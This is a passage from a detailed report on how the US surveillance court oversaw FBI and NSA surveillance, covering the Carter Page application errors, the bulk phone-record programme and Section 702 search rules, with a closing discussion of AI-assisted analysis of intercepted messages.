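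The court responded publicly on 17 December 2019, eight days after the report. EPIC's *Intelligence Court Rebukes FBI* (2019) quotes Presiding Judge Rosemary Collyer, who wrote that the FBI's conduct called into question whether information in its other applications "is reliable". She gave the government until 10 January to propose new procedures. In March 2020 the court concluded there was "little doubt" the government had breached its duty of candour. It also barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review for their work on applications from preparing new ones during the review. The lawyer who altered the email pleaded guilty to making a false statement, and a judge sentenced him to a year's probation in January 2021.

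### The audit of 29 other applications

The investigators in Page's case told Horowitz that they had expected others to examine it closely. Most applications receive no such attention, so Horowitz's office began an audit of how the FBI had checked its facts in other applications to watch Americans.

The FBI had adopted the checking rules in April 2001 in response to the 75 errors. They are called the Woods procedures after Michael Woods, the FBI lawyer who wrote them. Field agents must review the draft, and so must the headquarters supervisor who swears to it. The FBI also keeps a "Woods file" of documents that support each factual statement.

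In March 2020 the auditors reported on 29 applications. The FBI could not find a Woods file for four of them, and the other 25 contained apparent errors or inadequately supported facts, according to a summary by Gordon (2020). ABA Journal's *FBI secret wiretap applications had errors and made assertions lacking factual backup* reported that FBI officials did not know whether three of the four missing files had ever existed. The inspector general's office wrote that it did "not have confidence" that the FBI had followed its own procedures.

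The auditors are unlikely to have reached this result through an unlucky choice of files. If one application in ten had a complete and accurate file, a random sample of 29 would contain no such file about 5 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is 0.047). This calculation assumes that the auditors picked at random, and it does not measure how serious the errors were. A misspelt name and a false claim about a meeting each count as an error, and the court might have approved many of the 29 even with every mistake corrected.

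### Did the accuracy reforms work?

The Woods procedures had been in force for more than fifteen years when the FBI applied to watch Page. Horowitz found that some agents and supervisors did not follow them, or "even appear to know" certain basic requirements. *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025) reports that further Justice Department review found widespread failures to substantiate facts in the FBI's applications. On this evidence, the 2001 reform failed, at least as the FBI carried it out.

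Agents could have followed the Woods procedures perfectly and still left out Page's work for the other agency. Documenting every statement in an application shows that the statements are true, but not that the FBI has included everything important. To address omissions, Horowitz recommended in 2019 that the form agents send to Justice Department lawyers cover information that tends to disprove the case against the target and anything that bears on an informant's reliability. He also recommended that agents recheck any fact they repeat from an earlier application.

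The government replied to the court on the deadline, in its *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* (2020), and the court ordered further measures that March. Congress made its own changes in 2024. emptywheel's *The Inspector General Report on Carter Page Fails to Meet the Standard* (2019) had already called Horowitz's recommendations worthwhile but insufficient. It accepted that the Page applications contained significant errors, but said Horowitz made the same kinds of errors in his report that he criticised.

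There is less evidence on these later reforms. Officials often cite the FBI's improved record since 2024, but the figures that Marquis reviews concern its searches of Section 702 data. They measure whether an agent had a proper reason to search for someone, whereas the errors about Page were in the facts that the FBI gave to a judge. A better test would repeat the audit on applications filed since 2020 and search the FBI's other records for facts that the agents left out.

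### What a sworn record is worth

One clear advantage of the system is that every application is in writing and under oath. Horowitz could count 17 errors because he could compare four written applications with the FBI's own files. Bates could compare the May 2011 letter with what the government had told the court in 2008. The STELLARWIND programme ran outside the court for years, so it produced no applications to check. A written record also makes it harder for an official to claim later that the judge knew about a problem.

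A judge cannot compare an application with the FBI's files, because the judge does not have them. Horowitz's staff reviewed more than a million documents to check the investigation that produced the four Page applications, and the court received 1,485 applications in 2016 alone. The Woods files were supposed to make checking easier, but four out of 29 were missing.

In all three episodes, people inside the executive branch found the errors and the court learned of them afterwards. This is only weak evidence that the judges were deferential, since even a very suspicious judge would have had nothing to compare the applications with. The judges' reactions are better evidence, and they did not soften over time. The judges barred one agent in 2000, refused part of a programme in 2011, and publicly questioned the FBI's reliability in 2019. But they kept approving applications while they waited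 for explanations.

A record also helps only after surveillance has begun. Horowitz published his findings more than two years after the last order on Page expired.

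## Court approval of phone-record searches, 2004 to 2019

For more than nine years the surveillance court allowed the NSA to collect records of almost every American's phone calls. In return, analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism. This is the closest precedent in the court's history for approving questions about protected data, because the judges relied on limits on searching, rather than on collection, to protect people.

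### How every call became "relevant"

Government lawyers first made the legal argument about internet data. In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to collect phone and internet metadata in bulk without the surveillance court's approval, as part of a programme called STELLARWIND. He ended the internet collection in March 2004, after Justice Department lawyers questioned the legal basis of some of the programme. The government then asked the court to approve the internet collection.

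Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved the government's request on 14 July 2004, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, she wrote that the government wanted "a much broader type of collection" than in other applications for devices that log dialling data.

The law required the information to be relevant to an investigation. Kollar-Kotelly accepted that only a very small percentage of it would be directly relevant, but she reasoned that the whole collection met the requirement because the NSA could find the few terrorist messages only by collecting on a large scale. She wrote that senior officials' judgement about whether the method would work was "entitled to deference", according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent executive-branch agency that reviews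 counterterrorism programmes.

Phone records followed two years later. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed another part of STELLARWIND, and the phone companies handing over call records began to worry about their legal position. The government then sought a court order compelling them to provide the records.

The government chose the business-records provision. In 1998 the provision covered only four kinds of business, such as vehicle rental firms, and the FBI needed specific facts about the person whose records it wanted. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act extended the provision in 2001 to "any tangible things" and dropped the requirement for specific facts. In March 2006 Congress required reasonable grounds to believe the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

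Two months later the government argued that whole databases of phone records met this condition. It wrote that terrorists' calls were somewhere among the billions that Americans made, and that investigators could find them later only if the NSA stored everything now. It concluded that all the records were relevant because the method needed all of them. The government relied heavily on Kollar-Kotelly's opinion and again asked the court to defer to the executive branch.

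Its memorandum omitted several problems that the board later listed. Kollar-Kotelly had limited the internet programme to channels that were relatively likely to carry terrorist messages, but this request had no such limit. Section 215 provided for the FBI to receive records, but these would go to the NSA. The government wanted each day's new records for ninety days, although nothing in the provision clearly allowed an order for records that did not yet exist. Another statute barred phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include a Section 215 order. The government raised this last problem with the court only in late 2008.

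On 24 May 2006 Judge Malcolm Howard signed a ten-page order approving the request. Most of it set out rules for handling the records, and he wrote no opinion explaining why the collection was legal. The court renewed the programme about every ninety days, roughly thirty times, before any judge wrote such an opinion. No opposing lawyer was there to point out the missing arguments, but Howard might have noticed them himself if he had had to explain his reasons.

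Judge Claire Eagan wrote the first such opinion in August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks had made the programme public. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013) records that she heard Justice Department lawyers and sworn witnesses from the FBI and the NSA, but nobody opposing the government. She accepted the 2004 argument that terrorists used phones and the NSA needed the full set of records to trace them, and found it enough to clear what she called a "low statutory hurdle".

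### What analysts could search for

An analyst began with one phone number, called a seed. Before anyone could search for it, a designated NSA official had to find a reasonable articulable suspicion that the number was associated with a terrorist group listed in the court's order. Seven officials had this authority in 2006, and 22 had it by 2014. They needed facts they could state to support the suspicion, but those facts could fall short of probable cause.

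In an example from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one intelligence report shows that a man has emailed a known terrorism suspect to further terrorist activity, and another gives a phone number he is believed to use. Together, the reports justify searching the phone records for that number.

The rules were slightly stricter for Americans. The NSA presumed that an American number belonged to an American, and it could not base its suspicion solely on activities that the First Amendment protects. Attending a rally or a particular place of worship could still be part of the grounds for suspicion. Approval lasted six months for an American's number and a year for anyone else's, and analysts could repeat the search as often as they liked in that period.

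NSA officials approved phone numbers for searches without first showing them to a judge. Lawyers from the NSA and the Justice Department reviewed a sample of the justifications at least once in each ninety-day period. The NSA also sent the court a monthly report, which typically described one approved number as an example.

The official judged only the seed, but a search also returned the numbers that had been in contact with it (the first hop), the numbers in contact with those (the second hop), and the numbers in contact with those in turn (the third hop). The board calculated that if every number had 75 contacts and none of them overlapped, the first hop would reach 75 numbers, the second would add 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third would add 75 × 5,625 = 421,875.

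| Furthest hop allowed | Numbers added by that hop | Total numbers reached | Numbers whose full call records the analyst can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 75 | 1 (the seed) |
| Second | 5,625 | 5,700 | 76 |
| Third | 421,875 | 427,575 | 5,701 |

The last column matters most to someone like the woman in Washington. Suppose a terrorism suspect once called a travel agency, and she booked a holiday there. Her number, 202-555-0143, is two hops from his. With two hops, analysts can see that she and the agency spoke, when, and for how long. With three, they can see all her calls in the database, including those to her doctor. Until 2014 the court allowed three hops for phone records, although Kollar-Kotelly had allowed only two for internet data.

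The board's totals are too high because real contacts overlap, although businesses such as travel agencies have far more than 75 contacts, which would raise them. The NSA could remove such "high volume" numbers from the data, but the board's figures are still only an illustration.

In late 2012 the court approved an automated system that regularly searched for every approved seed and put the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". On the board's assumptions, searching for 300 seeds a year would fill the store with records involving over 120 million phone numbers. Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even using numbers that were under no suspicion. The court's orders did not require a log of those searches.

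### The alert list

In January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned at an NSA briefing that the agency had been breaking the search rule every day since the court's first order. The NSA had a system, built in the STELLARWIND years, that compared incoming phone records with a list of numbers that interested its analysts and notified them of any match. In an order that March, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) wrote that officials had approved only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on this "alert list".

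The court had not known this because the NSA had misdescribed the list. In August 2006 the agency reported that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number had met the suspicion standard, and it repeated this description in later reports. The NSA lawyer who drafted the original had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but none corrected it. According to the NSA's director, no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

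The U.S. government (2009) admitted that its descriptions were inaccurate and that the court had not authorised this use of the list, but asked the court to leave its order unchanged. The government also said that some NSA staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" data, not records still on their way into the database. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this reading "strains credulity", since the NSA decided when to archive a record and could have avoided the rule whenever it liked.

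The list was one of several violations. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records for 2,373 foreign numbers that had not been checked against the standard, without realising which database they were using. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to choose to turn on access to the phone records. One analyst did not install the new software and searched for five more unapproved numbers. Two others then searched for 280, apparently with the new software installed. In February 2009 the NSA found a second automated tool that had been searching the records without approval since May 2006.

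The officials who approved seeds may have applied the standard carefully throughout, since the main violations were in searches that nobody submitted to them. A judge in their place would also have missed the alert list. Approval protects people only if nobody can search the data without it, and the NSA had not designed its systems to ensure that.

### Six months of searches approved by judges

Walton's order of 2 March 2009 is the toughest response to a violation of the search rule in the published record. He wrote that the government was asking for the records of vast numbers of people who were under no investigation, which would ordinarily be enough reason to refuse. The court had agreed because officials swore that the collection was vital and because strict rules would control the searches. Walton found that the NSA had broken those rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively",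 and he no longer had confidence that the government was doing its utmost to follow them.

He nevertheless let the NSA keep collecting records, because the government had repeatedly told the court that they were vital to national security. But he barred its analysts from searching them without the court's permission. For each number it wanted to search, the government now had to file a motion with the facts behind its suspicion. If someone's life was in imminent danger, the NSA could search first but had to tell the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

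Walton also questioned what the programme had achieved. In nearly three years the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports naming 2,549 phone numbers, and the government cited three new preliminary investigations that resulted. He did not find the mere opening of a preliminary investigation "particularly significant". He ordered the government to explain, with a sworn statement from the FBI director, why the results justified keeping so many Americans' records.

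More problems emerged while the restriction was in force. On 30 April the NSA told the Justice Department that analysts were still breaking the rules for searching and storing the records, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases. In June the government reported that the NSA had put search results, including information about Americans, in a database open to other intelligence agencies. Walton ordered weekly reports of all such sharing.

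In August the government filed the results of its full review, with declarations on the programme's value and more detailed rules. At the next renewal, on 3 September 2009, Walton accepted these and let NSA officials approve seeds again.

The judge did not simply give in, because the government had filed what he told it in March to file. But the documents came from the same agencies whose earlier descriptions had misled the court, and he had no independent inspector to check them. He also seems to have treated approval by judges as a penalty to lift once the NSA had fixed its systems, since he did not make it a permanent part of the programme.

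By the government's account, compliance improved after 2009. Over the next four years, the government told the court of ten kinds of violation. Most were isolated, such as an email of search results sent to a mistyped address. In one of the more serious cases, the NSA found nearly 3,000 files containing records it should have destroyed after five years.

The internet programme is stronger evidence of deference. It lapsed in the autumn of 2009, and the government asked in 2010 for "a much larger volume of metadata", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT*. Judge John Bates recounted the government's "frequent failures to comply" with earlier orders and still approved a wider collection. The programme ended in 2011 after the NSA decided its value was limited.

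### Judges approve the numbers again

In January 2014 President Obama directed that analysts search the phone records only after a judge had found reasonable articulable suspicion for the number, except in a true emergency, according to the Department of Justice's *Declassification of Renewal of Collection Under Section 501* (2014). He also cut the permitted hops from three to two. On 5 February the government asked the surveillance court for both changes, and Walton approved them the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

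The NSA searched for far fewer phone numbers once judges had to approve them. Its own officials had approved 288 numbers in 2012 and 423 in 2013, according to emptywheel's *I Con the Record Strikes Again* (2014). In 2014, when judges made the decisions for almost the whole year, the total fell to 161. These counts exclude refusals, so they don't show how often the judges refused.

Stricter approval may explain part of the 62 per cent fall in a single year. NSA officials could no longer settle doubtful cases among themselves, and an analyst with a weak case may have decided that a motion to a federal judge was not worth the trouble. Emptywheel's *I Con the Record's Annual Transparency* (2015) points out that the Boston Marathon bombing also took place in 2013, and that firm conclusions would need more data. The bombing may have raised the 2013 figure, but it can't explain the whole fall, since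 161 is also 44 per cent below the 2012 figure. Suspects who had read about the programme may also have stopped using ordinary phones, and analysts had less reason to run a search that returned only two hops.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2014) estimated that 248 known or presumed Americans were the subject of searches or business-records applications in 2013. The figure for 2014 was only slightly lower, at 227. Because it combines searches with business-records applications, this figure is a poor test of whether judges mainly turned away weak cases against Americans, though it should have fallen further if they had.

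On the board's assumptions, the tighter hop limit reduced the potential reach of searches much more than the judges' approval did. Ignoring overlap, 423 seeds at three hops could have reached 181 million numbers in 2013, while 161 seeds at two hops could have reached about 918,000 in 2014. Using fewer seeds cut the potential reach by a factor of 2.6, and removing one hop cut it by a factor of 75.

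### The dispute over the legal theory

In its January 2014 report, a majority of the board concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. It called the court's reading of "relevant" circular. If records become relevant because the government has a tool that works by searching all of them, the only limit on collection is the power of the government's computers. Terrorists also rent cars, book hotel rooms and borrow library books, so the same argument would let the government collect everyone's car rental, hotel and library records.

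Defenders of the programme replied that courts often let investigators demand large sets of documents to find the few that matter. The government argued that Congress had adopted this broad meaning of "relevant" when it wrote the word into the law. The board answered that the facts of the particular case had always limited such demands. A prosecutor who suspects a doctor of fraud can ask for that doctor's files, even though most of them may show no wrongdoing, but not for the files of every doctor in the country.

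The government's supporters also noted that Congress had twice extended Section 215 while the programme was running. The board replied that extending the law could not change its plain meaning, and that the public could not hold Congress to account for an interpretation it didn't know about.

The constitutional defence rested on *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the numbers a person dials, because the phone company already has them. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-158 Memorandum and Primary Order* (October 2013), Judge Mary McLaughlin wrote that *Smith* "remains controlling". The board thought *Smith* left the question open, because no court had considered collection of this size and duration.

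Opinion outside the secret court was also divided on whether the programme was lawful. Two of the board's five members did not accept that it was unlawful. In December 2013 Judge William Pauley, of the federal trial court in New York, heard arguments from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and still sided with the government. He wrote that the records were relevant because having all of them allowed the NSA's searches to be comprehensive. His ruling is evidence against the idea that judges could accept this theory only because they heard from one side.

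Another trial judge, in Washington, ruled that same month that the programme probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considered both decisions and renewed the programme on 3 January 2014, according to the U.S. government's *BR 14-01 Response* (2014). A phone company then challenged the order it had received, a rare instance of opposition before the court. The court found that the challenge was not frivolous but rejected it in March, according to its *BR 14-01 Opinion and Order* (2014).

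The ACLU appealed against Pauley's decision, and on 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court in New York, held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The Intercept's *Appellate Court Rules NSA's Bulk Collection of Phone Records Illegal* (2015) reports that Judge Gerard Lynch, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, called the government's argument about relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". Lynch noted that the government conceded most of the records were not directly relevant, and that it valued them because they might prove useful "at some unknown time in the future" (quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful*).

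The judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional or order it to stop. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, and Congress was already debating its future. On 2 June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection after a 180-day transition. According to the ACLU, the surveillance court let the NSA restart the programme for that period. In October Lynch wrote that Congress had "endorsed our understanding" of relevance, a claim that emptywheel's *The Second Circuit Attempts to Reassert Its Non-Definition of Relevant* (2015) examines.

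The board also examined the factual claim that the judges had accepted since 2004. Its members, who had access to classified files, could not find "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect in one case, but that person was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found them anyway. Judges may have good reasons to trust officials' predictions about a new method, but by 2013 the court had seven years of results and was still renewing the programme on the government's word that it was vital.

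### The replacement, 2015 to 2019

Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records. According to a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the government had to show a judge reasonable articulable suspicion about each seed, which was generally a phone number. The companies then sent the NSA the records within two hops of the seed. The court approved each search before the agency held the data, which is closer to what Congress designed in 1978.

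The court's orders covered few targets, but the NSA received a very large number of call records. According to the intelligence agencies' yearly counts, the orders covered 42 targets and produced about 151 million records in 2016, compared with 40 targets and about 534 million records in 2017. In 2018, they covered 11 targets and produced about 434 million records, or some 39 million per target.

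People with 75 contacts each could not generate nearly that many records. The counts include duplicates, because two companies may both report the same call, and a target may use several phones. If one of a target's contacts is a busy business, the order also brings in the records of everyone who calls it. A judge who approved one suspect's number had little way of knowing whether the order would bring in thousands of records or millions.

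In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the new law since 2015, because it had no authority to receive some of them. It blamed technical irregularities in the data from phone companies. By early 2019 it had stopped using the programme, and Congress let the authority lapse in March 2020. Judges had approved the targets but did not see the companies' systems, which produced the faulty records.

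## Approving search rules instead of searches under Section 702

From 2014 to 2019, a judge had to approve each phone number before the NSA could search for it or order its call records. For communications collected under Section 702, agency staff decide on each search themselves, under rules that a judge approves once a year. These data reveal more than phone records because they include the contents of emails, messages and calls. Savage and Barnes (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that the programme had 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024. Any message an American sent to one of those targets may be in the database.

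### What the judge reviews each year

In January 2025 the government sent the surveillance court three certifications for the coming year, each for a different group of foreign-intelligence subjects. It also submitted each agency's minimisation and querying rules, and targeting procedures, which govern how analysts decide that someone is a foreigner abroad who probably has useful information.

The judge had sixty days to rule. In an opinion dated 18 March 2025, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first checked that the certifications contained every statement the law requires, then considered whether the rules complied with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It also considered whether the agencies were likely to follow the rules, using their recent violations as evidence. If a judge finds a defect, the government must correct it within thirty days or stop the collection.

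No judge reviews individual searches in advance. Suppose a woman in Washington has a cousin in Lisbon whose messages the NSA is collecting. The FBI has received a copy of the messages, and an agent wants to search them for the woman. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for thinking the search is reasonably likely to find some, and word the search so that it doesn't bring up much else. He must also write down the facts and get approval from an FBI lawyer or supervisor, unless someone's life or safety is at risk. At the NSA, the agency's own lawyers must approve a search of message contents for an American. The Justice Department checks these searches afterwards and reports violations to the court, so the court might learn about the search for the woman if it broke the rules, probably in a batch with others.

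The court applies the Fourth Amendment to the "program as a whole" rather than to each search, weighing the intrusion on Americans against the government's need for intelligence. An agent who searches for the woman without good reason breaks the FBI's rules, but the programme stays lawful as long as such searches are uncommon enough.

Judges can be strict about the rules themselves. In February 2025 the court rejected the search rules for a new certification on drug trafficking. By law, information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it relates to protecting the country from certain threats, but information about an American must be necessary for that purpose. The proposed rules did not spell out the stricter test, which worried the court because the NSA could target minor figures in the drug trade, whose messages would include a great deal about Americans that had no intelligence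 value. A month later the court approved the other three certifications despite the same gap in their rules, because surveillance of their targets was less likely to collect such messages. The NSA and the CIA have since added the stricter test to their drug-trafficking rules.

### The FBI's logs and the 2018 ruling

To meet the 2018 law's record-keeping rule, the FBI proposed to log all its searches without marking which ones sought information about Americans. In October 2018 Judge Boasberg ruled that this did not satisfy the law. He also found fault with how the FBI searched. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, large-scale searches without suspicion contributed to his finding that the rules were deficient.

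The government appealed, and in 2019 the Court of Review agreed with Boasberg that the law required the FBI to separate Americans from foreigners in its records (*In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*). It did not decide whether the FBI's rules also violated the Fourth Amendment. The FBI then agreed to mark searches for Americans and to have agents write down their reasons before reading the contents those searches returned.

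Auditors cannot tell how often agents search for Americans if the log doesn't mark those searches, so Boasberg's objection made later audits possible. In its December 2024 report, the government counted 2,275 FBI searches for Americans in the latest quarter. It also found that staff had wrongly marked 56 searches as not involving an American and 261 as involving one, including 113 they mislabeled deliberately while testing software.

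The 2018 law also required a court order before FBI agents could read the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases. The intelligence agencies' yearly statistics recorded no such orders, although Justice Department reviewers found searches that had required one. Agents had to recognise for themselves when a search fell under the rule, and they had little incentive to check.

Congress replaced this requirement in 2024 with a ban on searches designed solely to find evidence of crime. The ban has exceptions for threats to life and for finding material that the government must hand over in litigation. By March 2025 the court had received notice of 471 searches for Americans under the litigation exception and none under the threat-to-life exception.

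### More than 278,000 improper searches

In April 2022 Judge Rudolph Contreras reviewed the programme after the Justice Department had reported far more violations. Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* puts the total at over 278,000 improper FBI searches of raw FISA data, which includes communications collected under traditional orders as well as under Section 702. This figure is a sum of reported violations, not a yearly rate.

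Agents had searched for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign connection to meet the standard for a search. A judge asked to approve the list of donors would probably have noticed the problem, since the list gives no reason to suspect most of the people on it.

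Contreras called the problems "persistent and widespread", according to National Review, but approved the programme for another year because of changes the FBI had made in 2021 and 2022. The software had previously included Section 702 data in searches by default. Agents now had to choose to include it, and needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. He warned that if the violations continued, the court might substantially limit the number of FBI staff with access to the data.

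This resembles Judge Walton's response to the phone-record violations in 2009, except that Walton took away the NSA's power to search until it had fixed its systems. Contreras only threatened to restrict access, even though there were more violations. But the FBI had already changed its software, whereas the NSA had not yet fixed its systems in March 2009. Large batch searches then fell from 51 in the spring of 2022 to five in the autumn of 2024, which suggests this part of Contreras's prediction was right.

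### The fall in FBI searches

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants a warrant rule, notes in its briefing *FISA Section 702* (2026) that most of the FBI procedures Congress wrote into law in April 2024 were already in place. Agents must give written reasons and get approval before searching for an American, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. According to ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), the FBI immediately suspends the access of staff involved in a violation.

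The number of searches fell steeply, though most of the fall came before the new law could have had much effect.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | What to know about the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 2.97 million | The FBI first reported 3.4 million |
| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Leaves out searches through a filter tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | May leave out searches through a second tool |

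The figures for 2021 come from Reason, and those for 2023 and 2025 come from a staff report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The 2024 figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The staff report shows a fall of about 87 per cent from 2023 to 2025, while the letter shows a rise from 2024 to 2025. Both are correct because they start from different years.

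The PCLOB staff found that 98.5 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans between April and November 2024 followed the rules. The surveillance court found 31 failures among 4,732 audited searches, a compliance rate of 99.3 per cent, but it counted only breaches of the three-part standard. ODNI reports a rate of 98.9 per cent. The differences between these rates are small compared with the fall in the number of searches. At a failure rate of 1.5 per cent, about 111 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 would have broken the rules, compared with roughly 45,000 searches in 2021.

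An average error rate can hide one office's poor record. In the Justice Department's reviews of 17 FBI field divisions, which covered searches for foreigners as well as Americans, 171 of 19,364 searches (0.9 per cent) failed the standard. One division accounted for 46 of those failures in only 396 searches, an error rate of 11.6 per cent. A judge who saw only the overall rate would have little reason to worry about that division, but the Justice Department also reported the breakdown.

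The PCLOB staff think the fall in searches shows that agents have stopped making unnecessary ones, but they worry that agents also avoid useful ones. Government officials told them about paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment for mistakes. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the board had only one of its five members left, too few to hold a vote. An ACLU lawyer told the outlet that the board was no longer the independent institution Congress had designed. This is a reason to treat the staff's judgements with caution, though the search counts come from the intelligence agencies rather than the board.

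Agents could plausibly be searching too little, because they can lose access over an improper search but are unlikely to be blamed for failing to search. The staff's summary gives no example of a threat that the FBI missed for this reason. It also reports that searches for people such as politicians, journalists and religious leaders, which the FBI classes as sensitive, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Agents were evidently still willing to run some of the searches most likely to get them into trouble.

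### When a filter is a search

All these figures depend on what counts as a search. In 2024 the Justice Department learned that an FBI system had an "advanced filter function". If an agent opens the collected messages of the cousin in Lisbon, the tool lists everyone who has exchanged messages with him and how often each person appears. The agent can then click on the woman in Washington to see only her messages. He does this without typing a search term, giving a reason or getting permission, and it does not add to the FBI's count of searches for Americans.

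One can argue that this is not a new search. The agent had already searched for the cousin lawfully and could have found the woman's messages by scrolling through the results, so the menu only saved him time. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that summarised the PCLOB staff report, officials did not at first see narrowing the results as a separate search.

But a rule on searches for Americans is supposed to apply when someone singles out an American, and the agent did that when he clicked on her name. If the cousin has sent 20,000 messages, hers may be private in practice until a tool pulls them out. The Justice Department also found a technical reason to treat the click as a search. In February 2025 it told the court that selecting a person sent a new request to the raw data, with that person's account as the search term, instead of only sorting earlier results. The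 FBI switched the tool off. The department had no past data to check whether agents had used it properly.

The court's ruling of 17 March 2026 applied to more agencies. It is still classified and is known through talking points the administration sent to Congress and an anonymous source who spoke to Savage and Barnes. Savage and Barnes reported that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI had similar tools for narrowing the results of a search on a foreigner. The court ruled that using such a tool to look for an American's messages counts as a search for an American. The agencies had to redesign the tools to follow the search rules or, apparently, stop using them.

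If that account is accurate, the ruling may depend on whom the analyst is looking for rather than on whether the computer sends a new request to the database. That test would be harder to avoid by changing the software. The administration was at first undecided about appealing, but the Daily Caller News Foundation later relayed a *New York Times* report that the Justice Department was appealing.

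### What the missing searches do to the figures

The PCLOB staff and the Brennan Center disagree about the first tool. The staff says officials misclassified a feature and then corrected the mistake, and that the FBI now records its use. The Brennan Center calls it an evasion of the 2024 law and says the FBI was systematically breaking the rules. It argues that the violations continued in 2025 through the second tool, so the counts for that year are incomplete at all three agencies.

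Neither account shows whether anyone meant to avoid the rules. The Brennan Center itself says that the Justice Department seems to have accepted the second tool, which suggests that government lawyers disagreed with the court about the law and makes it less likely that FBI agents were hiding something. Whatever the motive, the Brennan Center is right about the figures, because nobody logged the searches and the Justice Department therefore could not count or audit them.

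The gap affects the compliance rate even more than the count. The 98.5 per cent covers only the searches that agents logged from April to November 2024, before the FBI switched off the first tool. Suppose agents logged 5,518 searches that year, of which 83, or 1.5 per cent, were improper. Suppose they also clicked on 5,000 Americans in the menu, and a tenth of those clicks had no good reason. Then 583 of 10,518 searches would be improper, and compliance would be 94.5 per cent. The 5,000 and the one-tenth are invented, and the real figures could be far lower, but nobody can now determine them.

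Still, unlogged clicks can't explain the whole fall since 2021. To match that year's total, agents would have had to use the filter on nearly three million Americans in 2024. They would also have been working from much less data, because the FBI now receives the communications of only about 3 per cent of Section 702 targets.

The court's handling of the tools gives mixed evidence about whether it defers to the government. It ordered the government to investigate the first tool in September 2024, and six months later it approved the yearly rules with the tool's past use still unexamined. In 2026 it reportedly ruled against all three agencies on what the law means, but still approved another year of collection. As with the alert list in the phone-record programme, the judges had approved rules for searching without knowing that staff had a way to search outside them.

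### Searches that nobody types

Automated systems make the definition harder to apply. The March 2025 opinion describes an NSA system that searches Section 702 data using the identifiers of people the agency targets under Executive Order 12333, which covers surveillance abroad. The NSA had not confirmed that each search met the standard. The government replied that its policies kept the targets within the legal definition of foreign intelligence, and that suspending the searches would "significantly degrade" the agency's work. The court did not think the information fully supported the government's conclusion. It approved the search rules anyway and asked for a better explanation by 1 May, including whether the system could search for Americans.

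Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to read messages could identify Americans whose names or numbers the analyst never typed. Suppose an analyst asks it to summarise the cousin's dealings with a shipping company and list anyone in the United States who seems to be helping him. The software reads thousands of messages and names the woman in Washington. The law requires the agencies to record search terms that identify an American. The log might keep the analyst's question, but it would contain no such term.

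The software might also look up her number on its own while answering. If each such lookup counts as a search for an American, one question could create hundreds of searches, each needing written reasons and a supervisor's approval beforehand. If none of them counts, the software can single out any American in the data without triggering the rules. The definition proposed to the House Rules Committee in April covers any automated technique to "detect or retrieve" information. It would probably include both the question and the lookups, and it might also include a spam filter.

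EPIC (2026), which is campaigning to change the law, says the government wants to use AI on Section 702 data and on information bought from data brokers. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups argue that AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data on a large scale. This matters because the present rules partly rely on analysis being expensive. An agent with thousands of messages has to choose which to read, but software can read all of them.

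One relevant safeguard is that an NSA analyst must review Section 702 information before the agency shares it. In March 2025 the court ordered the government to report promptly any change to that requirement. A person would therefore see the woman's name before the NSA passed it to another agency, but the software would already have found her.

### The law lapsed and the collection continued

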